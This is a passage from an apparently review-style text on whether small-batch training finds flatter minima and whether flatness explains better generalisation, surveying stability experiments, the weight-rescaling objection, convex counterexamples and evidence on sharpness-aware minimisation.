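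Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, looked for both limits in a language model with 150 million weights, trained on 3 billion tokens with Adam at batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences. At several points in training, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, froze Adam's rescaling, continued with step sizes and batch sizes from a quarter to four times the originals, and counted how many runs diverged. Noise set the limit with small and medium batches, so a smaller batch could cause divergence, while curvature set it with the largest batches. They had to remove the most extreme 1% of sequences first, because otherwise a single outlier made nearly every run diverge.

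Cai and colleagues concluded in 2026 that language models trained with very small batches stay away from the edge of stability. But they varied only the step size, and Meterez and colleagues argue that this cannot separate instability due to noise from instability due to step size.

### Whether flatter solutions generalise better

Flatness explains why small batches give better test accuracy only if small batches lead to flatter solutions and flatter solutions generalise better.

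There is good evidence that small batches lead to flatter solutions than large batches when the step size is the same. Keskar and colleagues originally observed this, and Andreyev and Beneventano found it in every setting they tried. The claim is less certain when large batches use larger steps, because larger steps also lower the sharpness. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness can also drop late in training for a reason unrelated to noise. Cohen and colleagues attribute this drop to the network's growing confidence in its predictions, which flattens the loss.

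One argument that flatter solutions generalise better is that they are simpler. At a flat minimum, rounding the weights barely changes the loss, so the model can be described briefly, and simple models tend to overfit less. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) traces this argument to work by Hinton and Zemel and by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. According to *Flatness and Generalization* (2026), theorists have proved bounds based on the stability of flat minima only for a few settings, such as two-layer networks.

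The best-known objection, from Dinh and colleagues, is that rescaling the weights can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the model's predictions. For example, the model that predicts y as a·b·x, with loss ½(ab − 1)², fits the data perfectly whenever ab = 1, and its sharpness there is a² + b². With a = b = 1 the sharpness is 2, and with a = 10 and b = 0.1 it is about 100, but the predictions are identical. The same rescaling works in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Multiplying the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 doesn't change the network's output.

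The objection shows that sharpness alone cannot determine how well a model generalises. Sharpness and generalisation could still be correlated among the minima that training normally reaches, because ordinary initialisation and training may avoid such lopsided weights. The objection also does not apply to definitions of flatness that are unaffected by rescaling.

Other results are harder to answer by redefining flatness. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, prove that on some smooth convex problems, flat minima of the training loss can have a high population loss while sharp minima generalise optimally. They also show that an algorithm that follows the gradient of the highest loss near the current weights quickly finds a flat minimum, but that this minimum can generalise badly. Like the other convex constructions, these are worst cases, so they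 show only that flatness does not guarantee good generalisation.

The evidence from neural networks on whether flatter minima generalise better is mixed. *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* (2026) calls the evidence for a correlation between flatness and generalisation abundant, and sharpness-aware minimisation often improves test accuracy. But *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) finds counterexamples, in networks trained with batches of 128 and 1,024, where the flatter minimum generalises worse. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023) describes a case in which sharpness-aware minimisation generalised perfectly, although some of the flattest solutions generalise poorly, so the method must do something useful besides reducing sharpness.

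*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports that weight decay, data augmentation and even sharpness-aware minimisation often lead to sharper minima, sometimes with better generalisation. In its small classification problems, a tighter boundary between classes increased sharpness even when the model made no errors on new data. Keskar and colleagues had already found that several remedies for large-batch training narrowed the accuracy gap but still led to relatively sharp minima.

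*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that an explanation based only on flatness leaves out dataset size, and that flat minima may generalise poorly when data are scarce.

If flatness explained SGD's advantage, GD should match SGD once its step size is large enough to force the same sharpness. The closest available evidence is from Geiping and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs with gradient clipping but no penalty, where doubling GD's step size barely changed its accuracy, which remained below SGD's. This is only weak evidence against flatness as the explanation, because clipping shortened the longest steps and may have kept the larger step size from flattening the solution.
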